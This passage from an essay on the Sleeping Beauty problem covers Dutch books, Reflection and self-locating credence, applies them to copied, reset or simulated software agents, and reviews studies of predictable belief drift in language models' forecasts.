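Conitzer notes that Briggs's proof tacitly assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking. When she doesn't, an evidential decision theorist has to decide which of her other choices her present choice is evidence about.

The two-coin book shows how much this matters. Suppose a follower of the Halfer Rule has seen heads and is considering the £4 ticket that pays £6 if the coins differ. She gives HH, HT and TH credence 1/3 each. If she takes her choice as evidence only about wakings at which she has identical evidence, she expects to buy two losing tickets in HH but only one winning ticket in HT or TH:

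1/3 × (−£8) + 2/3 × £2 = −£1.33

She declines. Her fair price is £3, or half the payout, which is also what she would pay after learning the day, so the book fails. But the offer is the same whichever face she sees, and she may think that if she accepts after seeing heads, she would also accept after seeing tails. In that case, she expects to buy two tickets in every world:

1/3 × (−£8) + 2/3 × £4 = 0

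Now £4 is a fair price, and the book succeeds. The same calculation for each kind of agent gives these prices, before she learns the day, for a ticket that pays £1 if the coins differ:

| | Causal | Evidential, linking only wakings with identical evidence | Evidential, linking all wakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer Rule | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder rule | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

After learning the day, all these agents would pay 1/2, so a bookmaker can exploit any who would have paid a different price earlier. He exploits the thirder who would pay only 1/3 by reversing the order, first selling her a ticket on a match for 2/3 and then one on a difference for 1/2. The first two columns follow Briggs's pairing, but in the third the evidential halfer is no longer protected from exploitation.

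An evidential thirder who links all her wakings avoids a Dutch book in this experiment, but Conitzer has a separate one against her. In that one, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, with the usual loss of memory, and sees only the colour of her room. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's, which means white after black and black after white.

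| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sunday: 20 for a ticket that pays 42 on grey | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday: 24 for a ticket that pays 33 on opposite | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday: the same ticket, unless the room is grey | No bet | +9 | +9 | No bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

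Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three worlds remain, and each contains exactly one white-room waking, so halfers and thirders agree that each has credence 1/3. Her credence that the second coin landed on opposite is therefore 2/3. A causal decision theorist declines the second ticket, because she expects it to pay 2/3 × 33, or 22, and it costs 24. An evidential decision theorist who thinks she would make the same choice in a black room expects to win 9 twice if the coin landed on opposite:

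2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

She accepts, and by the same reasoning she also accepts in a black room. Yet on Sunday she could have calculated that always accepting has an expected value of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24, or −3. She goes wrong because seeing a white room has ruled out the one world in which a bet in a black room loses, so she judges what she would do in black rooms from a biased selection of worlds. Since halfers and thirders have the same credences here, Conitzer blames evidential decision theory for the loss.

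Beauty could avoid the Dutch book by treating her choices as linked only when she has identical evidence at each waking. Conitzer thinks this would be unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we should also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know that the side matters to her. If a brain scan had shown Beauty that different parts of her brain make decisions in white rooms and in black ones, she could treat the choices as unrelated. But a scan might also have shown that the colour makes no difference, and an evidential decision theorist would then have no reason to treat them as unrelated. The book still works if she is only 99 percent sure that she would choose the same way in the other room.

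The book doesn't depend on amnesia either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account. The researchers wake one twin whenever the original Beauty would have been in a white room, and the other whenever she would have been in a black one. The twins, who can't communicate, make the same bets as Beauty and lose the same amount. Conitzer acknowledges that a loss by two people less clearly shows irrationality, since rational people with different goals can harm each other, but these twins have exactly the same goals.

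Evidential decision theory therefore gives a follower of the Halfer Rule little protection against Dutch books. To escape both the two-coin book and Conitzer's, she must believe that her choice after seeing heads is no evidence of what she would choose after seeing tails, even when she knows that the face of the coin doesn't affect how she decides.

### Do betting odds reveal credences?

In 2006 Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argued that credences and betting odds can differ in cases like Sleeping Beauty, so Dutch book arguments about such cases may fail. For example, an evidential halfer has a credence of 1/2 in Heads but will pay at most a third of the payout for a ticket on Heads, so anyone who inferred her credence from her bets would mistake her for a thirder.

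The objection has force against Hitchcock's book, but Milano notes that it also threatens the traditional idea that a person's credence can be measured by the odds she considers fair. A standard argument for making credences obey the probability rules depends on that idea. Briggs observes that an agent's odds and credences can differ in this way only when she may be betting at several positions in one world. Once Beauty knows that it is Monday, she has one position in each world, so her odds should match her credences whichever decision theory she accepts. The objection therefore doesn't protect the Lewisian halfer from Draper and Pust's book.

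Schwarz rejects the objection in a 2008 blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, but still denies that Hitchcock's kind of book refutes halfers. In his view, a halfer should be a causal decision theorist, bet in line with her credences and accept the loss. In his version, she can pay £40 at each waking for a ticket that pays £100 on Heads. Her expected total depends on what she does at both wakings:

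| | She also buys at the other waking, if there is one | She doesn't buy at the other waking |
|---|---|---|
| She buys now | −£10 | +£10 |
| She doesn't buy now | −£20 | £0 |

Whatever Beauty does on the other day, she is £10 better off if she buys now. But she will reason the same way at every waking, so her expected loss is £10, when she could have lost nothing. A further bet, which costs £65 and pays £140 on Tails, turns this expected loss into a certain loss of £5. Schwarz compares her with someone playing a prisoner's dilemma against a clone. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A causal decision theorist defects because she can't control her clone, and Schwarz thinks she is right to do so. Beauty can't control her other waking either, so her loss doesn't show that her beliefs conflict.

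A commenter objected that the clones are two people, who needn't care about each other's losses, while Beauty bears all of hers. Schwarz replied that this makes no difference, because caring about the total doesn't let Beauty control how she bets on the other day. The commenter accepted that causal decision theory has this consequence, but not that the theory is right, and pointed out that on Sunday Beauty would clearly prefer never betting to always betting. This remains uncomfortable for Schwarz, since Beauty would pay to prevent her own policy. But the discomfort comes from causal decision theory, which gives the same advice in the clone game, where everyone knows what day it is.

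Schwarz's defence works only when the loss depends on choices made at a waking that Beauty can't control. In the two-coin book, she loses £1 today whatever she does on the other day, and she makes both of today's purchases herself, a few minutes apart. In Draper and Pust's book, she trades once on Sunday and once on Monday, and her Tuesday waking plays no part even if the coin lands Tails. Their book is especially awkward for Schwarz because it exploits the Lewisian position he defended in 2025.

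## Artificial agents that run as copies, lose memory or lack a clock

An operator can erase a program's memory, much as the fictional amnesia drug erases Beauty's, by restoring a saved copy of the program. Halpern calls imperfect recall "the norm, rather than an unusual special case" for computers as well as people. Halpern adds that computer scientists normally judge whether a claim is true at a point in a program's run, because they want to reason about what happens while the program is running. Computer science was already using something very like the centred worlds that philosophers had to argue for.

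Reflection follows from conditionalization when an agent's possible later evidence divides the worlds without overlap. Software can fail to meet the conditions for this in several ways:

| What happens to the program | What it lacks | A human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| An operator restores an earlier state, or old input drops out of memory | Perfect recall | The diner who will forget his spaghetti |
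| An operator runs several instances at once | Knowledge of which instance it is | Dr Evil and his duplicate |
| It can't read a clock, or an operator pauses it without telling it | Synchrony | Collins's prisoner |
| Somebody feeds it simulated input | Knowledge of whether its situation is real | The man in Fairfax and the replica of his brain |

Halpern's two conditions don't cover the second row. His points specify a time but not an agent, because the model treats the reasoning agent's identity as given. An instance with a complete log and an accurate clock meets both conditions, perfect recall and synchrony, but may not know which of two identical instances it is.

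These gaps are easier to close in software than in people. An operator can give each instance a clock, a log and a serial number. But the instance must also be able to trust them, and anyone who can restore a program's old state can also restore its old log and set back its clock.

### Telling a simulation from the real case

Thought experiments like Sleeping Beauty face two general objections. Their details may be incoherent, and our intuitions about such strange situations may mislead us. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) answer the first objection by replacing the human subject with an AI agent, by which they mean any decision-making system that runs on a computer, from a short script to a language model. We can say exactly what it is to copy such an agent, erase its memory or run its code in a simulated environment. They grant that our intuitions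 about these cases may still mislead us.

An agent that knows somebody may be simulating it can have purely self-locating uncertainty. It may know how the simulations work and what happens in each without knowing whether it is in one. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with the question of whether humans live in a simulation. Discovering that we did would change our whole picture of the world, not just our beliefs about where we are in it.

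In their main example, two agents are about to play a prisoner's dilemma once. Before they choose, a device simulates their meeting and shows them the result. If the simulated agents have no such device, an agent that has watched a simulation knows that it is real and does better by defecting, so the simulation achieves nothing. The simulated agents therefore get a device too, and so do the agents they simulate. To stop this from going on forever, the device refuses 1 percent of requests. Each agent, real or simulated, sees either a refusal or a stack of finished simulations, and has to choose without knowing how many levels of simulation are above it.

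If the device agrees to each request with probability p, the probability that an agent is n levels below reality is:

pⁿ × (1 − p)

When p is 0.99, an agent should have credence 0.01 that it is real, however many simulations it has watched. Defecting benefits it only if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above will see what it does and may respond. Two agents can therefore sustain cooperation, just as they could if they expected to meet repeatedly. They can also sustain unfair arrangements, such as the first agent letting the second exploit it whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten.

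Halfers and thirders needn't disagree about the figure of 0.01. Each level of the stack has a different number of simulations below it, so no two levels of the same run have the same information when they choose. The thirder rule and the Halfer Rule then agree, though Lewis's rule may not, because it generally favours worlds in which the agent acts fewer times. The dispute returns if each agent has to consent before the device starts the next simulation, because the agent has then seen nothing that distinguishes its level from the others.

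A designer could therefore avoid much of the dispute by making sure that no input occurs twice in the same run, though this wouldn't restore Reflection. In Conitzer's experiment with white, black and grey rooms, no colour occurs twice in a run, and halfers and thirders give the same credences. But Monday's room is always white or black, and either colour raises Beauty's credence that the second coin landed on "opposite" from 1/2 to 2/3. If two instances of a program replaced the two wakings, anyone who knew the design could predict the first instance's change in credence.

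Kovarik and colleagues raise two objections to their own assumption that agents can't recognise a simulation. First, simulation might not reproduce consciousness, and an agent might be able to tell whether it is conscious. Second, a capable agent could always run some unexpected experiment that would expose the simulation. The second objection has some force for an agent that can act in the physical world, but much less for a program that only reads and writes text, since whoever runs it controls everything it reads.

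### Two coins and two instances

Conitzer's two-coin experiment needs no drug if we replace the two wakings with two instances of one program. An operator tosses two fair coins, starts both instances from the same saved state and shows each a different coin. Neither knows whether it is instance 1 or instance 2. As before, the Halfer Rule lowers each instance's credence that the coins match from 1/2 to 1/3 when it sees its coin, then returns it to 1/2 when the operator reveals the instance's number. The thirder rule keeps the credence at 1/2 throughout.

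In this case, a halfer can't attribute the shift to forgetting, because each instance remembers everything that has happened to it. Both can also have accurate clocks, but neither can tell which instance it is.

The operator could also check the instances' answers by repeating the experiment 1,000 times and asking every instance how likely it is that the coins match. About 1,000 of the 2,000 answers will come from pairs whose coins do match. An instance that always answers 1/3 has an expected squared error of 5/18, or about 0.28, while one that always answers 1/2 has an error of 0.25. Schwarz averages the errors within each world instead of adding them, but that doesn't change which answer does better here, because every world contains two instances. A halfer can still justify 1/3 by scoring heads and tails separately and averaging within each world for each score, but this counts every mismatched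 pair twice and every matched pair only once.

An ordinary family could face the same question as Ann and Ben, who each saw one of the coins. Two children learn that their uncle has flipped a coin for each of them, but not which coin is whose. When they are twenty, their parents show each one separately how their own coin landed. Suppose the girl is right-handed, her brother is left-handed, and she sees heads. There are eight equally likely worlds, since each of the four results can occur with the first coin belonging to either child. Her evidence leaves four of them, and the coins match in two of those. Even the Halfer Rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the coins match once the worlds specify which coin belongs to which child.

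Real children always differ in some way like this, so no one finds the answer 1/3 tempting for long. But two instances that start from the same state and receive the same input may not differ at all. An operator could correct the Halfer Rule's answer by randomly labelling one "left" and the other "right", even though the labels, like Van Horn's coloured marbles, have nothing to do with the coins.

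### What instances must agree on when they talk

If the two instances can exchange messages, they soon agree, because each reports the face it saw and both then know whether the coins match. Agreement is harder to reach when one party knows who it is and the other doesn't.

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if people start from the same prior credences, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those current credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the credences, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief*, Caie asks what happens when some of the people are unsure who they are. He considers "epistemic confidants", two people who have shared all the information they can with each other. He argues that there should be at least one rational way of updating that guarantees that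 such people agree about the world.

His test case involves Esme, who goes to sleep in a red room before someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, a perfect duplicate of her will wake in a blue room at the same moment as she does. Each sleeper wakes with her eyes closed and opens them a little later. Adam stays awake in a third room and learns nothing about the coin. Before Esme opens her eyes, she and Adam talk through a computer. If there is a duplicate, the computer merges the two sleepers' identical messages into one and sends Adam's replies to both. Their credences in heads are:

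| Position | Esme, eyes closed | Esme, after seeing the red room | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Thirders disagree with Adam before Esme opens her eyes, and Lewisian halfers disagree with him afterwards, so Caie's principle counts against both views. Double halfers never disagree with him. Software could reproduce the case exactly if a monitoring process took Adam's place and a program that may be running twice took Esme's.

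A thirder can reply that the conversation has not made Esme and Adam equals. Esme knows that Adam knows what *Esme* believes. But with her eyes closed she might be the duplicate, and Adam doesn't know whether there is a duplicate, so she can't say that Adam knows what *she* believes. If confidants must know this about themselves, she and Adam don't qualify until she opens her eyes. This condition saves the thirder's position but not the Lewisian's, because the Lewisian's disagreement comes after Esme knows who she is. Caie finds the condition tempting but rejects it because it implies that two people could talk for as long as they liked and still fail to share their evidence about a coin.

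The thirder's reply looks better if we ask whether a middleman could profit from the disagreement, as Conitzer's middleman profited from Beauty and the Prince. He can exploit the Lewisian's disagreement with Adam, but not the thirder's. Suppose he buys a ticket that pays £6 on heads from the thirder Esme for £2.50 and sells it to Adam for £2.80. After heads he gains 30p. After tails the duplicate also sells him a ticket, so he has paid £5 and loses £2.20, because he can't sell Adam the spare ticket without revealing that there is a duplicate. If Esme is a Lewisian, he waits until she has seen the red room, then buys the ticket from Adam for £3.20 and sells it to her for £3.80. He gains 60p however the coin landed.

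In *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief*, Caie also proves a result about confidants who conditionalize on the same prior, one that gives equal weight to every position within a world. They must agree about the world if their group includes every individual that any of them might be. Otherwise, they may disagree. In one of Caie's examples, two confidants with the same prior have credences of 1/2 and 1/3 in the same claim, because one of them might be a third individual who isn't in the conversation. Instances that pool their information can therefore count on agreement only if the group includes every instance that any of them might be.

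### What logical induction guarantees

All the results so far assume an agent with unlimited time to calculate. A real program may be uncertain about a distant digit of pi even though nothing it could observe bears on the answer. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a theory of such uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their reasoner, a logical inductor, gives every sentence of a formal language a credence each day and treats these credences as market prices. It must set them so that no trader with a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a computer can do this in principle, though their algorithm is far too slow to use.

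Two of their theorems are close relatives of Reflection. Let φₙ be the sentence under consideration on day n, let Pₙ be the inductor's credence that day, and let f(n) be some later day. The theorem of no expected net update is that, as n grows:

Pₙ(φₙ) − (expected value on day n of P_f(n)(φₙ)) → 0

This is the martingale property in the limit, and it holds for any series of sentences that a program can generate quickly enough. As in a Dutch book, if the inductor's prices were predictably going to rise, a trader could buy today, sell later, and repeat this without end.

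The self-trust theorem is closer to van Fraassen's 1984 principle. Roughly, the inductor's present credence in φₙ, conditional on its later credence in φₙ being above p, is at least p in the limit. The theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold because a sharp one would lead to paradox with sentences such as "my credence in this sentence will be below 1/2", which a formal language can express.

Neither theorem sets a date by which the inductor's errors must be small, so it could violate Reflection badly for the first trillion days and still satisfy both. The theorems also don't cover self-location. The algorithm receives the day's number as an input, can recompute all its earlier prices, and produces a single series of credences, so it has a clock, a complete memory and no copies. Its language can describe what instance 1 and instance 2 each see, but has no sentence for "I am instance 1".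 The theorems show that limited computing power doesn't prevent a reasoner that already knows where and when it is from satisfying Reflection in the long run, but they support neither halfers nor thirders.

### Requiring Reflection at every step

A designer might require that an agent's present credence always equal its expected later one. This rule is easy to state, and an observer can check it without knowing the facts being forecast. Checking it would also reveal the Halfer Rule's shift in the experiment with two instances.

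But the rule gives bad advice to an agent that is about to lose information, like Talbott's diner, who will forget that he ate spaghetti. If an operator is going to delete a log tonight, the rule would require today's instance to doubt a test result that is still on the screen. For a program with limited memory, this could happen every day. The rule would also give anyone who could tamper with the later instance a way to control the present one, much as it would require people who expect to take the drug LSQ to believe today that they will be able to fly.

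Copying also makes the rule unclear. If one later instance sees heads and another sees tails, their credences may differ, so there is no single "later credence" for the earlier credence to match. The designer could average them, but would then have to decide whether to weight instances or worlds equally, which is what halfers and thirders disagree about.

### Requiring it only where nothing is lost

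A narrower version of Reflection would apply to a step from one state to a later one only if four conditions hold. The later state must occur exactly once in the agent's future, wherever the agent might now be. The agent must be able to recognise that state when it is in it, and must still have all its present information then. It must also expect to reason then as it does now, as Briggs's Qualified Reflection requires. Under these conditions, the possible pieces of later evidence can't overlap, so the usual derivation of Reflection works for an agent that conditionalizes its credences over positions.

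The familiar cases sort themselves like this:

| Step | Does the requirement apply? | Who violates it? |
|---|---|---|
| From dinner to having forgotten it | No, because the diner loses information | |
| From seven o'clock to a true 11:30 in the prisoner's cell | No, because he can't recognise the moment | |
| From Sunday to a waking in Elga's experiment | No, because there are two wakings after Tails | |
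| From seeing a coin to learning one's instance number | Yes | Followers of the Halfer Rule |
| From Sunday to Monday evening, after Beauty learns the day | Yes | Lewisian halfers |

This gives sensible results, but halfers won't accept it as neutral. Suppose an operator starts one instance if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and tells each its number after a minute. The requirement applies between the time before the launch and the moment when instance 1 learns its number, so instance 1 should then have credence 1/2 in heads. The requirement also applies during the minute of waiting, so, as in Titelbaum's argument about Monday evening, an instance that doesn't yet know its number should have a credence below 1/2 in heads. A double halfer therefore has to reject the requirement for that minute, even though the instance runs without interruption, loses no information and knows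 it is about to learn its number.

A more practical weakness is that the requirement may apply to few cases. It doesn't settle what the instances should believe if no one ever tells them their numbers. It also doesn't help if a simulation could send the message "you are instance 1", because the instance would not then know that it had reached the state it anticipated. If an operator constantly copies and resets a program, the requirement may not cover most of the interesting steps.

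### Choosing a policy instead

A designer could also leave credences alone and require only that every instance follow the policy that looked best before launch. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible input.

One reason to prefer this is that good credences don't guarantee good results. In 2013 the philosopher James Shaw published a game in which Beauty wakes once after Heads and four times after Tails, and presses a button at each waking. A thirder who follows causal decision theory earns $200, although another policy would have earned her $250 on average. Shaw took this as evidence against thirding. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, replies with a game that has no coin at all ("de se" is another term for self-locating). Beauty wakes exactly three times, with the usual loss of memory, and presses Left or Right each time. Her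 total payment depends on how often she presses Right:

| Times she presses Right | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose she is sure that she makes the same choice at both of the other wakings. If she presses Left at both, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300. If she presses Right at both, pressing Right now raises it from $0 to $100. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right every time and earns $100, when she could have earned $200 by always pressing Left. Nobody disputes her credences of 1/3 for each day, so they can't explain the lower payment.

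Conitzer then adds a coin that has a 99 percent chance of starting this game. Otherwise, Beauty plays a second game, in which she gets $100 each time she presses Left. If her credences are correct, she still always presses Right and earns $99 on average. If she reverses them and is 99 percent sure that she is in the second game, she always presses Left and earns $201 on average. This mistake more than doubles her earnings, so what an agent earns can be a very poor guide to what it should believe. An agent that chose its policy beforehand would press Left without making the mistake.

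Credences and earnings are much more closely connected in what Conitzer calls additive games, where Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she later knows, and the payoffs from her wakings add up. He proves that a thirder who follows causal decision theory always acts in line with the best policy in these games, while a halfer who follows it sometimes doesn't. Someone who chooses a policy beforehand weights the payoff at each waking by the probability of the world in which it occurs, and the thirder rule weights the wakings in the same proportions. A thousand instances that each serve a different customer might be playing an additive game, if what matters is the total benefit. Conitzer doesn't think this result necessarily settles what Beauty should believe.

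Choosing a policy beforehand also protects the agent from Dutch books, provided it has considered all the bets it may face. It would see that the bets together guarantee a loss, and would choose a policy that declines at least one. It can do this without deciding between causal and evidential decision theory, because it considers all its instances' choices together.

The drawback is that people often want forecasts from a program as well as actions. The best policy for answering "How likely is heads?" depends on how the operator scores the answers. In Elga's experiment, the dispute between halfers and thirders becomes a choice between averaging the instances' errors within each run and adding them up. This is some progress, since the operator can make the choice openly and for practical reasons. In the experiment with two coins, both ways of scoring favour 1/2, which rules out the Halfer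 Rule's answer without any appeal to Reflection.

Whoever chooses a policy also needs credences about the world before the launch, and can't list every input that the program might receive. An instance that receives an unforeseen input has to form its own credences. If it knows that it is about to learn more and will lose nothing in the meantime, it still has no good reason to hold a credence that it expects to revise in a known direction.

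## Tests of whether language models' forecasts drift predictably

Researchers can test for foreseeable revisions by asking a language model for a probability, letting it reason or showing it more data, and asking again. If an observer can predict which way the probability will move, the model lacks the martingale property. In these studies a model's "belief" means only the probability its output expresses, so the results don't depend on whether models really believe anything.

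### Filling in missing data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, studied how models learn from examples in a prompt. Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to make up the other 50. Because the patients come in no particular order, the model's prediction for patient 51 should equal its average prediction for patient 100, taken over all the results it might make up for patients 51 to 99.

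They tested this with models that are now old: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed each model 50 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had it write many continuations of 25 or 100 tosses. They then made two checks:

- The average result should stay the same all the way along a continuation.
- The difference between two later tosses should be unrelated to the toss just before them. This check catches a model that tends to alternate heads and tails, even if it writes the right number of each.

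A model failed a check if its result fell outside the range that an ordinary Bayesian calculation produces with the same sampling. Most models passed on continuations of 25 coin tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common on continuations of 100. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when given 100 numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 and made to generate 50 more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on synthetic medical records that paired a symptom with a disease.

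Falck and colleagues concluded that this kind of learning isn't Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are the easiest to excuse, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 percent chance of going astray at each step has a 63 percent chance of doing so within 100 steps. The failures on the normal data and the medical records are harder to excuse, because those continuations were only 50 and 40 items long.

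The models' probability of heads on the *next* toss drifted as the sequence went on, because they treated the order of the data as informative when it wasn't. This differs from a foreseeable change of mind about a single question, such as whether the 100th toss will land heads. A language model writes one item at a time, so its probability of heads on the 100th toss is automatically the average of the probabilities it would give after each possible sequence of earlier tosses.

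### Reasoning that reinforces the first answer

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing Reflection by following a model's forecast on a fixed question while the model reasoned. The paper used three kinds of question: forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. The six main models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, with no special instructions, with instructions to doubt its first opinion, or with instructions to argue only for that opinion.

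For each combination, they fitted a straight line to the changes in forecast:

change in forecast = intercept + slope × earlier forecast + error

The slope is the Martingale Score. If the martingale property holds, the slope and the intercept should both be zero, apart from chance variation. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise more, or fall less, than low ones. He et al. call this belief entrenchment because the model's reasoning seems to reinforce its initial opinion.

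With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. The three exceptions all came from paper decisions where the model was told to defend its first opinion. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for disputed opinions. He and colleagues give 0.086 for paper decisions, which matches the average of the slopes' absolute values; with the signs included, the average is 0.057. These figures are for a single step, so the effect can build up over long reasoning. Telling a model to doubt itself made little difference. The average slope was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

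Debate had mixed effects. For forecasts, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero. For paper decisions, the debate slopes averaged 0.143, well above those for step-by-step reasoning, though a debate step may contain more argument than a reasoning step. A pooled analysis led He and colleagues to conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but that conclusion seems justified only for the forecasts.

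The slope alone doesn't prove entrenchment, because its meaning depends on the intercept. Suppose the slope is 0.1. If the intercept is −0.05, a forecast of 0.8 rises to 0.83 and a forecast of 0.2 falls to 0.17, so both become more extreme. But if the intercept is 0, they rise to 0.88 and 0.22, so the model drifts towards "yes" whatever its initial forecast. He et al. fit an intercept but report only the slopes.

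The score also may not describe the reasoning model's own opinion. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave its own probability estimate after each step; the reasoning model was not asked for its estimates. Two people repeated the judge's task on 20 and 18 problems, and their estimates correlated with the judge's at 0.88 and 0.72. This suggests that the judge reads the arguments much as a person would, but an argument can persuade a reader without reflecting a change of opinion in the model that wrote it.

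### Noise that looks like overreaction

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite pattern. They also showed that measurement error alone can produce such a pattern, because apparent falls tend to follow high readings and apparent rises tend to follow low ones. Suppose a model's forecast stays at 0.5, but a judge reads it as 0.6. The judge's next reading will be 0.5 on average, so the forecast will seem to have fallen. If the judge first reads it as 0.4, it will seem to have risen.

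The error enters the earlier forecast with a plus sign and the change with a minus sign. For a perfectly rational agent, the fitted slope in a large sample will be:

slope = −(noise variance) ÷ (belief variance + noise variance)

If the agent's true forecasts have a variance of 0.04 and the noise has a variance of 0.01, the slope is −0.01 ÷ 0.05, or −0.2. All but two of the 108 slopes in He and colleagues' main results have a magnitude below 0.2. But this noise can't explain their positive slopes, because it lowers slopes. If it affected their data, the true slopes were higher than those reported.

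To remove the bias, Akke and colleagues take the reading from one step earlier and divide its covariance with the latest change by its covariance with the current reading. The noise in the earlier reading is absent from both the change and the current reading, so it drops out. They tested the method on 300 simulated campaigns by a perfectly rational agent, with noise added to its forecasts. The ordinary slope was −0.035, which would wrongly suggest overreaction. The corrected slope was 0.002, with a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero.

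The correction assumes that the judge's errors at different steps are unrelated. If an error partly persists into the next step and then fades, some negative bias remains. For example, a judge might overrate an option in two consecutive rounds because the model described it confidently in both.

Akke and colleagues asked five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) to find the best combination of ingredients or components in a limited number of trials. In one task, a model had to choose a base, a ligand, a solvent, a concentration and a temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a batch of experiments and then saw the results, which came from published data. Some prompts named the chemicals, some gave only their properties, and some disguised the task as a choice among unrelated objects such as cars and trees. The researchers left one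 of the seven datasets out of their analysis of beliefs because its options were hard to separate. The other six provided 13,484 pieces of reasoning, from which a judge model estimated how likely each option was to belong to the best combination.

They also used excess movement, a measure that the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed. It compares how much a set of probabilities moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If an agent goes from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, movement is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32, and uncertainty falls from 0.5 to 0.18, also by 0.32. A Bayesian expects the two to be equal on average. Noise inflates movement, so this measure needs a correction too.

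After correction, the slopes were negative and excess movement was positive at every step and with every kind of prompt. The first batch of results moved the models' forecasts about three times as much as later batches did. Estimates based on the experiments the models chose, rather than on the reasons they gave, showed the same pattern. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data.

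Overconfidence could produce the same result without any mistake in updating. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to events that happen 60 percent of the time, and 0.2 to events that happen 40 percent of the time. When the outcomes become known, the forecasts that started at 0.8 will average 0.6 and those that started at 0.2 will average 0.4, so regressing the change on the original forecast gives a slope of −2/3. Her credences may still satisfy Reflection, because she expected the outcomes to match her original forecasts. An observer can predict the revision only because he has a record of her past forecasts.

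The probabilities that the judge extracted were overconfident, but Akke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models or the judge caused this. The disguised tasks are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since a model that doesn't know what it is choosing among has little prior knowledge to be overconfident about. But it might still trust its first guesses too much.

The two studies are compatible, because the models in the first had only their own reasoning, while those in the second received new results each round. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared models' updates with ideal Bayesian updates in games, and found that the models' updates became less coherent, and often too small, as play went on. Models' errors evidently vary with the setting, so one correction couldn't remove them all.

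### Training a model to agree with its later answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, needed no judge because they used multiple-choice questions and could read each option's probability directly from the model. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question many times in a row, with the previous answers kept in context. A model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so its average probabilities should stay the same. Instead, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

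Two remedies reduced the drift, and they worked best together. The first, answer seeding, starts the sequence with a few answers that the model has already given independently to the ordinary question. The second is further training with a self-consistency loss, which penalises the difference between the model's probabilities for an earlier answer and a later one. The loss treats the later probabilities as fixed, so training pulls the earlier ones towards them.

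Neither remedy made the model much more accurate than it is when it answers once in the ordinary way. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions, with the percentage of correct answers first and the Brier score second. The Brier score is the squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better:

| | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 61.2%, 0.563 | 80.5%, 0.298 | 78.0%, 0.345 |
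| Repeated answers, no remedy | 46.0%, 0.625 | 62.6%, 0.522 | 50.0%, 0.643 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2%, 0.509 | 80.7%, 0.328 | 78.0%, 0.432 |
| Extra training, five seeds | 62.2%, 0.512 | 80.5%, 0.287 | 77.0%, 0.330 |

Repeated answering made results much worse, and seeding alone restored accuracy. Training with five seeds gave about the same accuracy as one ordinary answer and a slightly better Brier score on all three sets. With one seed, the trained model's Brier score was better than an ordinary answer's on TinyMMLU but worse on the other two sets. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reducing drift doesn't reliably improve calibration, and that their method stabilises a model's answers whether or not they are correct.

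The second row of the table shows that training a model to match its later forecasts helps only if the later forecasts are better. Without seeds, the probabilities settled down, but the answers over a long run were much less accurate than one ordinary answer.

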